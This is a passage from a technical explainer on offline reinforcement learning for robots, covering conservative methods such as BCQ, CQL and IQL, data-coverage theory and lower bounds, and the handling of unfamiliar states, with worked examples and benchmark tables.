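Suppose an arm in the log goes left 60% of the time, straight ahead 38% and right 2%, and τ is 0.3. The ratio for going right is about 0.03, so the rule excludes it. This is sensible if the few recorded moves to the right were accidents. But if going right is the only way around a new obstacle, the robot can't choose it, even though the log contains examples. BCQ excludes such actions for the sake of reliability, and it depends on G being accurate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the behaviour policy may be especially hard to model when the data comes from several sources, as it does in many robot logs.

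### CQL lowers the estimates

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method from Kumar and colleagues, leaves all actions available but makes unfamiliar ones look worse. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared Bellman error)

Both averages in the penalty use recorded states. Training lowers the values of actions that the current policy favours and raises those of actions in the log. α sets the strength of both effects, which cancel if the policy already matches the recorded behaviour.

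Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, give the result of a single update, where π_β is the behaviour policy:

Q(s, a) = (Bellman target) − α × (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1)

Suppose the recorded policy goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, the new policy goes left 10% and right 90%, and α is 0.1. Going right has a ratio of 9, so its estimated value falls by 0.8. Going left has a ratio of about 0.11, so its estimated value rises by about 0.09. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the estimate falls by about 0.71.

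Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value in a recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for an individual action can still be too high, as the increase for going left illustrates. The proof also assumes that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action, because the ratio in the formula would otherwise require division by zero.

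Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, mostly from simulated robots. D4RL scales its scores so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The table compares CQL with cloning and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online method with no special protection against unseen actions.

| Dataset | SAC | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
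| Hopper, expert data | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Walker2d, expert data | −0.3 | 125.7 | 153.9 |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| Hopper, random and expert data | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d, random and expert data | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91.1 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert data | 53.0 | 1.3 | 92.5 |

On pure expert data, caution prevents reinforcement learning from failing almost completely, but cloning does about as well on two of the three robots. The benefit is larger when the data mixes good and bad behaviour, because cloning copies both, while CQL can use the rewards to tell them apart.

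However, if α is too large, low estimates can keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour even where the log contains good evidence for something better. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines a conservative penalty with updates that follow the recorded run for several steps instead of one. This brings the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy and makes them less pessimistic. The method consistently outperformed one-step methods on D4RL.

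### IQL learns only from recorded actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid estimating the values of unseen actions during training. The simplest way to do this would be to replace the maximum in the Bellman update with the value of the next recorded action, but that would give the value of continuing to behave as the recordings did, which is too low if most of the recorded behaviour was poor.

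Implicit Q-learning (IQL) therefore trains a second network, V(s), to estimate what the better recorded actions in a state are worth. For each recorded action, let u = Q(s, a) − V(s). The network minimises the average of

|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. (This τ is unrelated to BCQ's threshold.) When τ is 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary average. When τ is 0.9, an action better than V(s) counts nine times as much as one that is worse by the same amount, which pulls V(s) upwards. The resulting quantity is an expectile.

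Suppose the log contains ten grasps from similar states, one worth 1 and nine worth 0. Their average value is 0.1. The expectile is about 0.21 for τ = 0.7, exactly 0.5 for τ = 0.9 and about 0.92 for τ = 0.99. The expectile approaches the best recorded value as τ approaches 1, but never exceeds it.

IQL then updates Q with the recorded reward and next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × V(s′)

Keeping Q and V separate matters when outcomes are partly random, because a clumsy push that succeeds once by luck should not count as a good action. The Q update first averages over the outcomes of each action, and V is then weighted towards the actions with higher averages. When a log contains each exact state and action only once, this averaging depends on the network generalising across similar records.

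Finally, IQL trains the policy by cloning the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))) so that actions with higher estimated values count for more. With β = 0, this is plain cloning. In the grasping example, a β of 3 gives the successful grasp about 20 times the weight of each failed one. Because there are nine failures, a policy that matched these weights would still choose a failed grasp about 31% of the time. With a β of 10, it would almost never choose one.

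The method can still combine parts of different recordings. If one run goes from A to B and another from B to C, the value of reaching C passes back through B to A, even though no run made the whole trip. D4RL tests this with a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. Across six maze datasets, Kostrikov and colleagues report a total score of 378.0 for IQL, 303.6 for CQL and 100.2 for cloning. On nine walking and hopping datasets, IQL scored 692.4, CQL scored 698.5, and cloning only the best 10% of runs scored 666.2. Value estimates add much less when the log already contains nearly complete solutions.

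IQL gives up any improvement that would require an unrecorded action, and its results depend on settings such as τ. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for walking and hopping. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high τ lowered IQL's total return by 16.2% in its tests. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which uses IQL as the value learner for a newer type of policy, gives 0.7 as the typical setting. Even if training avoids unseen actions, the robot may still take one, because the final policy may average two good recorded movements.

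All three methods also train only on recorded states, although the robot may reach others when it runs.

### When the right amount of caution varies

CQL's penalty and IQL's weighted cloning both act as distribution constraints, keeping the new policy's action probabilities fairly close to the recorded ones. A support constraint is looser: it rules out actions the behaviour policy would never take but lets the new policy choose freely among the rest. If the behaviour policy made the right move only 5% of the time, a support constraint allows the new policy to make it every time, while a distribution constraint discourages this.

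Singh and colleagues show why the difference matters when the recorded behaviour is consistent in some states and varied in others. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many different ways, some of them bad. A good policy should follow the data closely at the light and be selective when merging. The usual methods use the same setting in every state for how closely to follow the data.

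The team built a maze with narrow corridors, where the recorded policy moved carefully towards the goal, and wide rooms, where it wandered. CQL's penalty for always making the same move is 19α in a room if the move appears 5% of the time in the data, but only about 0.05α in a corridor if it appears 95% of the time. A large α therefore made the policy copy the wandering and get stuck in the rooms, while a small α let it hit the corridor walls. IQL-style weighted cloning failed in the same way.

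Singh and colleagues reweight the data that CQL compares the policy with. They train an additional policy to find poor actions that are common in the log, then use it to set the weights so that the penalty no longer favours those actions. The new version succeeded in 80% of maze runs.

A support constraint is hard to apply where coverage is thin, because a single recorded example shows that an action was possible but provides little evidence of its value. Someone still has to choose how rare an action can be before the method excludes it, as with the threshold in BCQ.

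This problem may not show up on the standard benchmarks. Singh and colleagues developed a measure of how unevenly a policy departs from the data across states, and found generally low values on D4RL. They suggest this may explain why distribution constraints have performed so well there. Many real robot logs combine data from several operators or scripts, so they are more likely to be uneven.

### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

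A method can score well on a benchmark without learning much from the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies using five offline methods, including CQL and IQL. On several Hopper datasets, policies trained on the wrong rewards often moved better than both the behaviour policy and one trained by behaviour cloning. Some beat policies trained on the true rewards.

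Hopper recordings end when the robot falls, so they contain many states in which it is upright and none from after a fall. A cautious method assigns low values to actions that lead outside the recorded states. The policy therefore learns to keep the robot upright, whatever the reward labels are. Staying upright is also most of what a good score requires, since longer runs in these datasets tend to earn more reward. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently cautious method approximately maximises the rewards it is given among policies that keep the robot within the log's coverage.

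Part of the effect depends on how they prepared the data. Before training on the wrong rewards, they removed the last step from Hopper and Walker2d runs that had ended early, so the data no longer included the fall.

The effect weakened when staying within the data was not enough to do well. All the HalfCheetah runs last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate how well the robot did, and policies trained on wrong rewards there mostly did no better than cloning. Wrong rewards also did more harm on Hopper and Walker2d datasets that mixed many policies, because the robot could stay within the data in many ways, including bad ones. More varied recordings can therefore hurt if the rewards are unreliable, even though they allow a better policy when the rewards are right.

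Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset had 10 runs of a competent script and 100 runs of the same script with noise. Successful runs ended with a signal that the robot had reached the goal, while failed runs ran out of time. When trained on wrong rewards, the two most cautious methods generally matched or beat cloning on new goals. But cloning often beat offline reinforcement learning with the true rewards.

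The comparison with cloning can also depend on who ran it. For a simulated hand learning to turn a pen from human demonstrations, Kumar and colleagues list a score of 34.4 for cloning and 55.8 for the better version of CQL. Kostrikov and colleagues list 63.9 for cloning on the same task, which would be higher than both of those scores.

To separate these effects, Li and colleagues recommend training each method on wrong rewards as well as the true ones. They also propose a measure of how much the data alone favours good behaviour:

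(best achievable return) / (best achievable return − worst return after training on the wrong rewards)

If the best return is 100, the measure is 10 when the worst policy trained on wrong rewards gets 90, and 1.25 when it gets 20. When the measure is high, a good score is weak evidence that a method can use rewards to improve on its data. Li and colleagues also warn that a cautious method may learn the wrong behaviour even from correct rewards if the behaviour that keeps a robot within the recordings conflicts with the task.

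## How much must the recordings cover for learning to be possible at all?

Cautious methods keep a robot close to the behavior in its recordings, which helps only if the recordings contain a good way of doing the task. How much they must contain depends on how well they cover the situations and actions that the new policy would produce, and on what is already known about the form of the value function.

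### The worst ratio in the log

Concentrability compares how often a policy takes each action in each state with how often the log contains the same pair:

C_π = the largest value of dπ(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states and actions

Here μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the recorded steps, and dπ(s, a) is its share of the policy's own steps, usually with later steps weighted less. For zone 7 of the ten-zone table, the ratio is 0.5/0.005 = 100. If the other nine zones split the remaining steps evenly, each has a ratio of about 0.5, so the largest ratio, C_π, is 100.

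This calculation ignores actions, and including them can only raise the figure. If the new policy always reaches down in zone 7, but the robot did so in only one of the five steps recorded there, the ratio is 0.5/0.001, or 500.

If the log doubles in length with the same pattern, zone 7 has 10 of the 2,000 steps and the ratio is still 100. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) treat a positive number divided by zero as infinite, so the ratio is infinite if the log has no steps in zone 7.

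The largest ratio matters because a learner's errors may be concentrated where the log is thinnest. Suppose a value network has an average squared error of 0.01 over the log, and all of it comes from zone 7. The squared error within zone 7 is then 0.01/0.005 = 2, and the average on the new job is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 100 times the figure for the log. Jiang and Xie use this reasoning to bound the error in a policy's estimated value, under assumptions about the candidate value functions discussed below. Leaving out a constant, the error is at most

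V_max/(1 − γ) × √(C_π × log(|F|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. V_max is the largest possible total reward, |F| is the number of candidate value functions and n is the number of recorded steps.

The log affects the bound through the ratio C_π/n, which is 0.1 for the original 1,000 steps. Doubling the log in the same pattern only halves the ratio. Adding 495 steps in zone 7 instead lowers C_π to about 1.5 and the ratio to 0.001, which makes the bound ten times smaller.

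The log doesn't need to contain whole runs of the new policy. Jiang and Xie give the example of a task with one state and two actions, left and right, where the recorded actions were chosen at random. A policy that always goes left has a ratio of only 2. But if a run lasts 20 steps, only about one recorded run in a million goes left every time, so a method that relies on matching runs would need an enormous log.

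### Covering every policy or one good policy

The standard guarantees for Q-learning without pessimism depend on the largest C_π over all the policies the learner might choose. The learner picks a policy because its estimated value is high, and nobody knows in advance which estimates will be wrong. The log therefore has to cover every policy the learner might choose, including those that drive the arm into the table.

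Sometimes no log of reasonable size can do this. If a task has 20 choices between two actions, and each sequence leads to a different state, there are about a million final states. However the team distributes its recordings, some policy will have a ratio of at least a million.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a much weaker requirement. It defines C* as the ratio for the best policy alone. C* is 1 if the best policy made all the recordings, and at most 2 if it made half of them, whatever the other half contains.

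This weaker coverage isn't enough for a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the log. Suppose a log has 999 attempts at one grasp, about half of them successful, and one successful attempt at another grasp that works only a quarter of the time. The learner chooses the second grasp because its recorded average is higher. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for every log size from 500 records up, there are problems where this rule earns on average nearly 0.3 less than the best action, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This happens even when more than 90% of the records show the best action.

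### Why pessimism reduces the coverage needed

Their remedy is to choose the action with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average reward minus a penalty for uncertainty:

b(a) = √(log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)))

A is the number of actions and N(a) is the number of times action a appears in the log. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.05 for the common grasp and 1.48 for the rare one. Their lower bounds are therefore 0.45 and −0.48, and the learner chooses the common grasp.

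This works because, with high probability, every action is worth at least its lower bound. The chosen action has the highest lower bound, so it is worth at least as much as the best action's lower bound. The loss is therefore no more than the gap between the best action's true value and its lower bound. Uncertainty about bad actions does not affect this limit. The same argument applies to any other well-covered action, so the learner does nearly as well as the best action the log covers well, even if the true best action is missing.

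For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues combine these penalties with value iteration, which computes values by repeated Bellman updates. The expected shortfall from the best policy is at most about

√(S × C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ × N))

where S is the number of states, N is the number of records, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The shortfall grows with the square root of the coverage ratio and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. It also grows steeply with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the robot must plan. If nearly all the data comes from the best policy (C* below 1 + 1/N), the rate improves to S/((1 − γ)⁴ × N). Ten times as much data then cuts the bound by a factor of ten, instead of about three.

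These formulas describe the worst case and are a poor guide to how many recordings to make. With 10 states, C* = 100 and γ = 0.9, this formula gives about 100 million records to keep the shortfall to 1 out of a possible 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. On the same basis, the paper's lower limit for any method is about one million. But both figures grow almost in proportion to C*, so a C* ten times larger requires about ten times the data.

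Even in theory, copying the most common action does better than pessimism for a single decision when more than half the records show the best action. With C* = 1.5 and 100 records, the expected loss from copying is at most about 0.003, while the bound for the pessimistic rule is around 0.12 before constants and logarithms. When less than half the records show the best action, copying can fail completely. This resembles the D4RL results, where cloning was competitive on expert data but did badly on mixtures.

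### Good coverage is not enough

The method above counts visits to each state, which is impractical for a robot with a camera because it almost never sees the same image twice. Such a robot has to generalise, so its learner searches a set of candidate value functions, such as those a neural network can represent. The weakest common assumption about this set is realizability, which means that the set contains the true value function.

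Most guarantees also assume Bellman completeness, meaning that applying the Bellman update to any candidate value function gives another function in the candidate set. Adding functions to the set can break this requirement, so a larger network may satisfy it less well than a smaller one. Jiang and Xie note that without completeness, a standard method of estimating a policy's value can diverge even with unlimited data and the true value function in the set.

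In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that concentrability and realizability are not enough on their own. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved them right. For any S of at least 9, they construct a family of problems with up to S states, two actions and only two candidate value functions. The concentrability is at most 16 for every policy, and the candidates include the value function of every policy. Yet any algorithm that uses fewer than

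c × S^(1/3)

records will, on at least one of these problems, fall short of the best policy by at least c′/(1 − γ), where c and c′ are fixed constants.

The number of records needed therefore has no upper limit, because the number of states, S, has none. With the constants in the proof, 1,000 records are too few once there are about eight trillion states. A seven-joint arm with 100 distinguishable positions per joint has 100 trillion states. However, a real arm behaves similarly in neighbouring positions, a regularity that the problems in the proof lack.

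In the construction, the robot makes only one choice that matters. It can take a known payoff of 3/8 or a gamble. The gamble leads to a random member of a hidden group within a huge set of intermediate states. From there the robot either succeeds, with a payoff of 1, or fails and gets nothing. Intermediate states outside the group lead either to failure or to another outcome, Z, whose payoff the log never shows. The robot has to work out which of two worlds it is in:

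| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of success from the hidden group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of reaching Z from the other states | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Intermediate records that end in success | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Intermediate records that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better choice | Known payoff | Gamble |

The gamble is worth 1/4 in world 1 and 1/2 in world 2, but the overall proportions in the log are the same in both. Records of the gamble's first step reveal some members of the hidden group. But each record covers only one step, and there are so many intermediate states that the log is unlikely to contain another record showing what happens next from the same state. The robot can tell the worlds apart only after states start to repeat.

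This difficulty comes from what Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call over-coverage: the log includes intermediate states outside the hidden group, which no policy can reach from the start. Without those records, the success rate in the log would give the answer directly. Concentrability doesn't capture this problem because it measures only whether the log has enough data on the states and actions a policy would encounter, not whether irrelevant records obscure that data. A robot allowed to try the gamble could find the answer in a modest number of attempts, regardless of the number of states.

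Over-coverage can occur even when policies produced all the data and every recorded state is therefore reachable, because the log may contain too many records from states rarely reached from the start. In this case, the number of records needed is at least a constant times the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)), where C is the limit on concentrability. This lower bound can still be very large. When C is 640, for example, the middle term is about a million.

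Both results apply to logs of separate steps. Robot logs usually contain whole runs, which would make the first construction easy because each recorded gamble would come with its outcome. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that whole runs are enough to evaluate a policy efficiently if concentrability is bounded and every policy's value function is linear in a set of features. Teams therefore have a good reason to keep the steps of each run together.

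### What can replace stronger coverage

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, give a method that needs the log to cover only one good policy and does not need Bellman completeness. Instead of estimating the value of every action, it looks for a weight for each record:

w(s, a) = dπ(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Each weight is the same ratio that defines concentrability, but here the method learns it for each state and action. A weight of 100 means the good policy takes this action in this state 100 times as often as it occurs in the log. The weights must be consistent with the physics, so that the policy enters each state as often as the previous steps imply.

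The guarantee also assumes that the learner has one set of candidates that includes the right weights and another that includes the right value function. These are the weights and value function for a slightly altered task, in which the policy is penalised for departing from the recorded distribution. The basic version requires the behaviour policy to be known, although Zhan and colleagues show that cloning can estimate it.

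A small example shows why the penalty is needed. From state A, going left leads to B and going right leads to C. Both are worth 1 to a robot that acts correctly, but at C only one of two actions earns the reward, and the log has no records from C. Without the penalty, the method cannot distinguish going left from going right, even with unlimited data, and a robot that goes right has to guess which action earns the reward. The penalty makes the robot go left, so it avoids that guess.

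This result is compatible with the negative one because anyone who had the right weights would know the hidden group. The weights are positive for states in the group and zero for the other intermediate states. A learner that doesn't know the group would need a candidate set of weights for every possible group. With only 40 intermediate states, half of them in the group, there are about 138 billion possible groups. The guarantee is therefore useful only if a team already knows something about which recordings matter.

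### Accurate values can still lead to a bad choice

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that a log covering one good policy isn't enough, even if the candidate functions include the optimal value function and satisfy Bellman completeness. This question had remained open. The result holds even with only four candidate functions and a coverage ratio of at most 2.

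In their construction, the robot first chooses between two actions. One earns a reward of 1 with probability 50%, and the other does so with probability 50% plus a small amount Δ. The better action eventually leads to state B, where a safe action earns another 1. The worse action leads to state A, where the safe action earns nothing. Of the other two actions at A, one earns 1 and the other loses 2, but the log contains only the safe action.

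In theory, the first two actions are worth 1.5 + Δ and 1.5. But the 1.5 assumes that the robot knows which action to take at A, which it cannot learn from the log. If the robot goes to A and acts cautiously there, it earns only 0.5 on average. Misjudging the first two actions by Δ can therefore reduce its average reward by slightly more than 1.

If Δ is 0.01, it takes on the order of 10,000 records to tell the first two actions apart by their immediate rewards. The robot could instead trace which one leads to B, but the path passes through a large set of intermediate states, so it would again need states to repeat. To bring the expected shortfall below ε, any algorithm needs at least a constant times

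(1/ε) × (the smaller of √S and 1/Δ²)

records. A similar limit applies to whole runs, although it also depends on the length of the task.

The same paper shows that two kinds of pessimism can lead to different choices. Suppose the data leaves two possibilities. In the first, action x is worth 1 and action y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. One common approach assumes the possibility whose best action is worth least, which is the second, and chooses y. If the first possibility is true, this loses 1 compared with choosing x. The other approach chooses the action with the best worst case, which is x, and loses at most 0.02.

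Liu and colleagues build a method on this second idea. It works under additional conditions, such as a clear gap between the best and second-best actions, or a penalty for straying from a reference policy. Their analysis also gives the first guarantee for CQL beyond look-up tables. The main combinations that theorists have settled, for logs of separate steps, are as follows:

| The log covers | The learner's candidates | Enough? |
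|---|---|---|
| Every policy | Include every policy's value function | No |
| Every policy | Include the optimal value function and are Bellman complete | Yes |
| One good policy | Include every policy's value function and are Bellman complete | Yes |
| One good policy | Include the optimal value function, are Bellman complete and linear | Yes |
| One good policy | Include the optimal value function and are Bellman complete, but not necessarily linear | No |
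| One good policy | Include the optimal value function and the right weights, with a large gap between actions or a penalty | Yes |

According to Che (2025), in *A Tutorial: An Intuitive Explanation of Offline Reinforcement Learning Theory*, it was still unknown in August 2025 whether policy-generated data that covers one good policy is enough for learning when the candidates include every policy's value function. This case is important for robotics, and Che suspects that such data is enough. The result from Liu and colleagues doesn't answer the question, because their four candidates leave out the value functions of most policies.

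### What a robotics team can measure

A team can count how often each region of the workspace appears in its log and which actions were recorded there. It usually can't calculate C_π for a policy it hasn't run, because dπ depends on how the robot and its surroundings respond. A model trained on the log could predict dπ, but it would be least reliable where the log has little data. C* is even harder to calculate because the team doesn't know the best policy.

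A more practical measure uses features instead of exact states. Suppose zone 7 is empty but lies midway between zones 6 and 8, which have half the data each. Give the three zones positions −1, 0 and 1, and assume that both the value function and the errors in its Bellman updates are straight-line functions of position. The raw ratio for a policy that stays in zone 7 is infinite. Jiang and Xie's feature-based version is

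φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

where φ is the policy's average feature vector, here (1, 0), and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the log. The result is 1, so the log covers zone 7 perfectly well. For a position of 5, far outside the data, it is 26. But if zone 7 contains an obstacle that makes the straight-line assumption false, the reassuring answer of 1 is wrong.

For a single state, this quantity is called a leverage score. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating these scores or density ratios before using a policy learned offline. If coverage is poor, Steier advises estimating a range for the policy's performance and waiting for more data before deploying it.

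The assumptions about the value function are harder to check, and Steier describes one of them, Bellman completeness, as rarely checkable in practice. One partial test is to fit value functions and see whether their errors on held-out data grow with the length of the task, which would suggest that the candidate functions are too limited. When outcomes are random, the obvious measure of Bellman error is misleading because it mixes the network's error with the randomness of the next state. Separating the two directly would require two independent outcomes from exactly the same state and action, which a simulator can provide but a robot's log almost never contains.

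All these results also assume that the physics and rewards are the same in the recordings and the new task, so even when concentrability is 1, they guarantee nothing if the arm is heavier than it was in the recordings.

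## Is the larger obstacle unfamiliar actions or unfamiliar states?

Several simulated experiments suggest that once a method has reasonable protection against unfamiliar actions, unfamiliar states often limit its performance more. BCQ, CQL and IQL guard against unfamiliar actions but train only on recorded states, so the robot's behaviour in other states depends on how the network happens to generalise. Newer methods often still focus on actions. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), for example, detects unfamiliar actions with a diffusion model of the recorded behaviour, although it also models the recorded states.

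*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an unfamiliar state as one that the robot can reach when it runs but that never occurs in the log. The robot may reach such a state by taking an unfamiliar action, so the two obstacles overlap. But it may also start somewhere new, get an unusual outcome from a familiar action, or be hit by a gust of wind, and avoiding unfamiliar actions does not prevent any of these.

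Even a large dataset can miss most starting states. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the simulated HalfCheetah robot starts each run with random offsets in 17 measurements, while a standard dataset of a million steps has only about 1,000 starts. Splitting each measurement's range in half gives 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations, and 1,000 starts can cover fewer than 1% of them. Many of these differences are too small to matter. States in a continuous world almost never repeat exactly, so the practical question is whether the policy still acts well in new ones.

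### Measuring a policy's errors on three sets of states

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared a learned policy π with a near-optimal policy π*:

error = average of (π(s) − π*(s))²

The policy's error is averaged separately over three sets of states. The training error uses states from the 95% of recorded runs that the policy learned from, and the validation error uses states from the other 5%. The evaluation error uses the states that the policy visits when it runs. If the training and validation errors are low but the evaluation error is high, the policy acts well in recorded states but badly in others.

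The team used six simulated tasks from D4RL. In two, a four-legged robot crosses a medium or large maze, and in another, an arm does kitchen jobs such as opening a microwave. In the other three, a hand turns a pen, uses a hammer or opens a door. For each task, the team trained policies offline with IQL, then let the policies continue learning from their own attempts.

In many of the tasks, this extra practice lowered only the evaluation error, and the robot's performance often improved while the training and validation errors stayed flat. The evaluation error was the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already be very good at learning what to do in recorded states, and that performance often depends on how well the policy generalises to the states it reaches.

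However, an error that stays flat isn't necessarily small. The new data came from states the robot visited during practice, so it may have helped little in other states. The evaluation error can also fall either because the policy acts better in unfamiliar states or because it avoids them, though unfamiliar states are the source of the trouble in both cases. Suppose a policy's error is 0.1 in familiar states and 0.5 in unfamiliar ones, and it spends 60% of its time in unfamiliar states. Its evaluation error is 0.34. If practice teaches it to stay in familiar states 80% of the time, the evaluation error drops to 0.18, even though its actions in unfamiliar states are no better.

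In another experiment from the same study, Park and colleagues separated the effect of generalisation from that of data quality. They trained cloned policies for the large maze with two descriptions of the robot's position. One used the ordinary x and y coordinates, and the other turned each coordinate into 32 smooth features containing the same information. The training and validation errors were nearly identical, but one policy performed much better and had a lower evaluation error. These policies had no value function, so mistaken value estimates could not have caused the difference.

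All of these results come from simulation, and π* was itself a trained policy, either supplied with the benchmark or trained until it stopped improving. Measuring error against π* can be misleading. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a policy that goes left counts as wrong whenever π* goes right. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but still found a strong correlation between evaluation error and performance. The main analysis also used only IQL. A learner without IQL's protection against unfamiliar actions might fail on unfamiliar actions first, as unprotected learners did in the Hopper tests by Fujimoto and colleagues.

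### Correcting actions while the robot runs

If a policy acts badly in a new state, the value network may still contain useful information about how to improve the action. Park and colleagues therefore add one line of code that adjusts each action just before the robot carries it out:

a ← a + β × ∇ₐQ(s, a)

The gradient, ∇ₐQ, is the rate at which the estimated value changes with the action, and β scales the adjustment. Suppose the policy proposes moving a joint by 0.20, and the estimated value rises by 0.5 for each unit of extra movement. With β = 0.3, the robot moves the joint by 0.35. The value network doesn't change while the robot runs.

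This correction improved on plain IQL in many of eight simulated tasks, often by a large margin. Value estimates are unreliable away from the data, but the correction makes only a limited change to one proposed action, whereas the failures in the Hopper tests came from repeatedly training a policy to seek the highest estimate. The size of the change still matters. The team set β as low as 0.0003 in the kitchen and as high as 1 for two walking and running tasks, and finding the right value on a real robot could take many trials.

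Unfamiliar states may not account for all of the gain. IQL's final step, weighted cloning, makes limited use of the value function even in recorded states, because it can only copy recorded actions with different weights. Park and colleagues compared weighted cloning with a method that moves the policy directly towards actions with higher estimated values while penalising departures from the recorded ones. The alternative did at least as well in 15 of 16 comparisons, and in one, a simulated walker learning from exploratory data, the score rose from 99 to 191. The run-time correction may partly compensate for weighted cloning's limited use of the value function.

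### Deleting part of a maze

*RAD* (2026) reports a more direct test of missing states. The researchers removed every recorded run that entered the bottom-right region of a maze, then started a simulated four-legged robot inside that region. In a milder version, they kept 20% of the region's data. They compared their method, RAD, with the established methods CQL, Decision Transformer, MOPO and DiffuserLite.

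| Maze | Region's data kept | Four established methods | Simple retrieval | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0% | 0.0 | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Medium | 20% | 0.0 | 15.6 | 52.2 |
| Large | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Large | 20% | 0.0 | 20.0 | 47.8 |

RAD searches runs that reached the goal reasonably quickly for states near the robot's current one. It follows those runs forward to find a promising target state and estimates how many steps away that state is. A diffusion model then generates a path to the target. The "simple retrieval" version gives the planner a nearby recorded position to aim for, without checking whether it is useful to go there.

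With the full data and the usual starting point, DiffuserLite scores 78.0 on the medium maze and 72.0 on the large one, and CQL scores 65.8 and 20.8. Their zeros in the deletion test therefore come from the missing data and the new starting points. Decision Transformer and MOPO score zero even with the full data, so their failures in the deletion test are less informative. CQL's caution about actions didn't help because the robot started outside the recorded states, before it had chosen any action.

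RAD still depends on recorded states being close enough to reach, which may be why it failed on the large maze with no data from the region. Its designers also chose how it measures closeness in the mazes, by position on the map. This works well for navigation, although the nearest recorded position could be on the other side of a wall. A robot arm in a cluttered kitchen has no equally obvious measure of distance. The search also raised the time per step in the mazes from 0.06 to 0.26 seconds, but choosing a new target only every ten steps removed most of the increase.

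The researchers created the gap on purpose, so the test shows how badly a policy can fail when states are missing, but not how often ordinary logs have such gaps.

### Steering back towards recorded states

A policy can also learn in advance to return to familiar states. State deviation correction (SDC), from Zhang and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. Add a little random noise to a recorded state, to imitate a robot that has strayed.
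2. Let the policy choose an action there, and use a model of the robot's physics, learned from the log, to predict the next state.
3. Use a second model to predict where the recorded behaviour would have gone from the original state.
4. Adjust the policy to bring the two predictions closer together.

SDC also uses CQL's penalty on unfamiliar actions, so comparing the two gives an idea of how much SDC's steering adds. In one test, a simulated agent had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. Training runs all began at a height of 0.8 or below on the map, while test runs began between 0.8 and 0.9. CQL largely kept to the recorded behaviour and failed, while SDC returned to the recorded route and did far better. The amount of noise mattered because with too little, the policy never practised in unfamiliar states, and with too much, the original next state was no longer a sensible target.

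*Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) uses an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to another. The method, OSR, trains the policy to choose actions similar to the model's predictions, including in noisy states. It avoids predicting the next state, which is difficult when the state has many dimensions. However, each noisy state in the training data is still labeled with the original action, which is right only if that action also works from the slightly displaced state. Pomerleau instead changed the steering direction for each shifted road image.

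To test recovery, Jiang and colleagues interrupted simulated robots with 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions, which stood in for an external push. The table shows how much of its normal score each method lost after 20 random steps.

| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 51.0% | 20.9% | 6.2% |
| Walker2d | 47.3% | 9.2% | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 32.5% | 17.8% | 3.2% |

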